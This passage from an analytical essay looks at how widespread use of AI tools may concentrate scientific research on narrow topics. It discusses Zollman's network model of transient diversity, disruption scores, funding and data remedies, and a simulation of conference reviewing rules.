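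Concentration also lets scientists exploit a real advance quickly. Suppose a field has 100 laboratories, each making one finding a year with the old methods. A new method triples that rate but can yield only 600 findings in all. If every laboratory adopts it, the field makes 300 findings a year and exhausts the method in two years. If ten laboratories keep to the old methods, the field makes 280 a year. It gives up about 7 percent of its annual output to keep ten groups skilled in the old methods.

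Lu and colleagues answer Kuhn in much the same way. They accept that convergence can be efficient, but say that a field can push its current approach hard and still keep some variety. Since nobody can tell in advance which line of work will lead to the next breakthrough, they want to protect variety now. How much to protect is harder to say. Keeping ten laboratories on other approaches makes more sense if the new method runs out in two years than if it lasts for thirty.

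As Hao and colleagues acknowledge, overlapping work can be useful as replication. Suppose 30 percent of the ideas that laboratories test are true, and that a study confirms a true idea 80 percent of the time and a false one 5 percent of the time. After one confirmation, an idea is about 87 percent likely to be true. A second, independent confirmation raises that to 99 percent, and a third adds less than one percentage point. On these assumptions, it is useful for two or three groups to work on the same question, but most of the effort would be wasted if ten did.

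The studies have to be independent, though. If they all use the same data set or the same weak comparison, as many of the fluid mechanics papers McGreivy reviewed did, they will repeat each other's mistakes. Lu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, which found that centralised scientific communities are less likely to produce replicable results. Groups also can't compare their results if they don't know about one another's work, which Hao and colleagues suspect is true of some groups using AI.

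Enthusiasm may be useful too. Gisler, Sornette and Woodard (2011) describe the Human Genome Project as a social bubble, in which enthusiastic supporters committed more than a cost-benefit analysis would have justified. They think such bubbles can fund ventures that nobody would otherwise risk. The project gave every biologist a free list of genes, though most went on studying the familiar ones. The AI boom has already produced AlphaFold2's database, but it could also produce many programs for the same narrow task, such as recognising wheat blight.

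### When scientists settle too early

Sensible people can converge on the wrong answer, as they did with stomach ulcers. From the late nineteenth century, doctors had two explanations for ulcers, bacteria and excess acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. Most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Warren saw it in 1979 using a different stain, and he and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers.

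The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case to introduce a model of how communities choose between methods. Each scientist in the model uses whichever of two methods seems better, makes 1,000 attempts with it, and sees the results of some colleagues. Scientists start with a belief equivalent to having already seen α successes and β failures. After s successes in n attempts, their estimate of the method's success rate is

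$$\frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

They learn nothing new about a method once neither they nor the colleagues whose results they see are using it.

Zollman compared groups in which everybody saw all the results with groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only the results of two neighbours. The rings more often ended with everybody using the better method. When everyone shares the same information, a chance run of poor results can make them all abandon the better method at once, and then nobody produces the evidence that would change their minds. In a ring, some scientists don't see those poor results, so they keep using the better method.

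The ranking reversed when the scientists began with very strong beliefs. With α and β drawn from 0 to 4, a few attempts could change someone's mind. With a range of 0 to 7,000, the average belief carried as much weight as about seven rounds of evidence. These stubborn scientists kept testing both methods for a long time, so they did best when they shared everything. In a ring, they often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Variety therefore helps only for a while. Zollman calls this transient diversity, which *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* describes as exploring rival theories in parallel for long enough to identify the best one and then converging on it.

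The model is less informative about large mistakes than the ulcer story suggests. Its two methods succeed 50 percent and 49.9 percent of the time, a difference of one success in 1,000 attempts, while luck typically changes the number of successes by about 16. If the rates were 50 and 40 percent, anybody who tried both methods would quickly see the difference. The risk of settling too early is greatest when the methods are hard to tell apart, which is also when choosing the wrong one does little harm. The ulcer mistake was harmful because the evidence was wrong in a consistent way. A study ten times as large with the same stain would have missed the bacteria too. The field needed somebody with a different technique, and a field in which everyone uses similar AI tools on the same data may have few such people.

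Experiments with people support part of the model. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on difficult statistical problems. Groups whose networks passed information around less efficiently consistently found better solutions. *Better than best* reports simulations in which groups did better when each member copied a randomly chosen solution that improved on their own than when everybody copied the best one available. If five laboratories all copy the leader, only one solution is left to improve, whereas several can survive for longer if each laboratory copies any solution better than its own. Both results concern groups working on the same problem, so they bear on the choice of methods more than on the choice of topics.

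The closest real-world evidence on topic concentration comes from Hoelzemann and colleagues, who found that moderately promising early leads delayed the discovery of disease genes, a measured harm from converging too early.

### Do broader fields do better?

If variety helps science, subfields that cover a wider range might produce more influential work. Hao and colleagues tested this on 252 subfields of the natural sciences by comparing knowledge extent with the average number of citations and the average disruption score in each period of AI's development. Nearly all the correlations were weaker than 0.1, so in those cases extent accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation.

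They conclude that variety does not hold a subfield back and probably gives it more opportunities. The numbers support the first claim but not the second, because they include no measured gain from variety. The same numbers equally support the conclusion that a narrow focus does not hold a subfield back.

This test could still miss a real benefit. If subfields do best with a moderate range, the correlation can be zero, as it is for three subfields with extents of 1, 2 and 3 and average citations of 4, 8 and 4. Lu and colleagues' argument is about what happens after a field has narrowed, so a comparison within one period could miss the harm. Citation counts also don't measure the loss from discoveries that nobody made. Plant scientists who ignored root rot would still cite one another's papers on leaves just as often.

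Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers have lower disruption scores than other papers, despite receiving more citations. They take this as a sign that AI papers mostly extend existing fields instead of starting new ones. The usual formula for the score is

$$D = \frac{F - B}{F + B + R}$$

where F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. Suppose a medical paper has F = 10, B = 5 and R = 35. Its score is 5 / 50, or 0.1. If its authors had also cited a famous machine learning paper that 10,000 others cite, R would be 10,035 and the score would be about 0.0005, although the medical finding was the same. Since AI papers cite computer science far more often than other papers do, their low scores may partly reflect their reference lists.

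### Data, grants and neglected subjects

AI papers tend to cluster where data are plentiful, so creating data where there are none may reduce concentration. Landsat and AlphaFold2 are the best evidence that this can work, but both left users to choose the question. A new collection of labelled cassava photographs would do less, because the labels limit the questions it can answer, and it might only create a second cluster of papers.

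Some subjects need new instruments before anyone can collect data on them. Hao and colleagues call for AI that extends what scientists can sense and test, instead of only analysing the data they already have. They argue that major discoveries have most often come from new ways of observing nature. For root rot, this could mean a scanner that images roots through soil. This is the most expensive form of the remedy, and scientists who build data sets or instruments for others often get little credit.

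Funders could also organise programmes by topic instead of method. A programme for "AI in agriculture" gives a laboratory a reason to stay with wheat photographs, whereas a programme for cassava disease lets applicants choose whatever method suits the problem and gives them no reason to add AI to a proposal that doesn't need it. But Myers found that it takes a lot of money to move scientists even a short way from their usual topics. Nobody seems to have compared programmes organised by topic with similar ones organised by method.

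In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), Evans suggests reducing the risk to individual scientists by rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or by funding people independently of their projects so that they can spread risk over several. If a risky project has a 10 percent chance of success, a scientist whose grant depends on one such project will probably end up with nothing, but one who can try ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one success. This calculation supports Evans's proposal, but it doesn't show that scientists with this freedom would choose neglected topics, since they might run ten safe projects instead.

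The evidence is clearer that programmes for neglected subjects have produced research materials than that they have changed what scientists study. During the NIH programme on little-known human proteins, research remained almost as unevenly spread across proteins as before. The case of PARK7, a protein associated with Parkinson's disease, suggests that targeted funding for a single subject can work, but a funder would have to choose subjects well, and many would still receive no such funding.

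Greater diversity among scientists may also reduce concentration. Messeri and Crockett recommend teams that vary in training and background, and cite evidence that interdisciplinary teams do more trustworthy AI research in biology and medicine. They also cite a finding that scientists' choice of topic is correlated with their race and gender, so a more varied profession would probably cover more topics. The Landsat newcomers are consistent with this, since they tended to study places closer to home.

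Requiring scientists to disclose their use of AI would not reduce concentration, because a paper on wheat blight that discloses it still adds to the number of papers on that topic. Castellacci and colleagues want disclosure so that employers and funders can tell what a person can do without AI. They treat the narrowing of topics as a separate problem, a harm that each AI user imposes on everyone else, which needs its own remedy.

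### Who reviews the papers

Peer reviewers help decide which topics a field accepts, and in computer science they seem to be under strain. Lu and colleagues examined 73,089 reviews from 2017 to 2025 and found that reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. They suggest that large numbers of newcomers have become reviewers and that AI methods now appear in papers outside many reviewers' expertise. Some of the fall could also come from changes in the mix of conferences, because only one conference in their list has reviews dated before 2021, while dozens have reviews from 2023 and 2024.

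Several leading conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues argue that this seemingly fair rule could narrow the range of work a field accepts. They simulated the rule because it is too new, and began too close to the boom in language models, for them to measure its effect directly.

Their simulated field has 100 scientists placed on a two-dimensional map of topics. Five of them submit about 20 papers in each round, and the other 95 submit about two. Each paper goes to three reviewers, who are more likely to receive papers close to their own interests, and the field accepts the top quarter. Scientists then drift toward the topics of their own papers, especially the accepted ones. The rule multiplies a scientist's chance of being chosen as a reviewer by

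$$w = 1 + \rho k$$

where k is the number of papers the scientist submitted and ρ is the strength of the rule. Over 120 rounds, a stronger rule pulled the accepted papers closer to the tastes of the five prolific authors.

The figures below use the formula to measure the power the rule gives those five, as their combined share of the weight w before any matching by topic. The last column adds a limit of five submissions per author, since some conferences have some form of this limit.

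| Strength of the rule (ρ) | Share of the five prolific authors | Share with a limit of five papers each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rule) | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 31% | 11% |
| 15 | 34% | 11% |

Most of the change comes from having the rule at all. However strong the rule is, the five can't exceed about 34.5 percent, their share of the submissions. Limiting submissions removes most of the effect while keeping the rule.

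The result also depends on two design choices. First, the five prolific authors start close together on the map, so extra reviewing by any of them pulls the field in the same direction. If they had started far apart, their tastes would have pulled it in different directions. Second, reviewers penalise a paper's distance from their own taste 7.5 times as heavily as its distance from its author's expertise, the simulation's stand-in for poor quality. Lu and colleagues call the simulation an "illustrative existence proof", not a prediction. It shows that a well-meant rule can narrow a field, which gives conferences a reason to check whether the topics they accept change after they adopt one.
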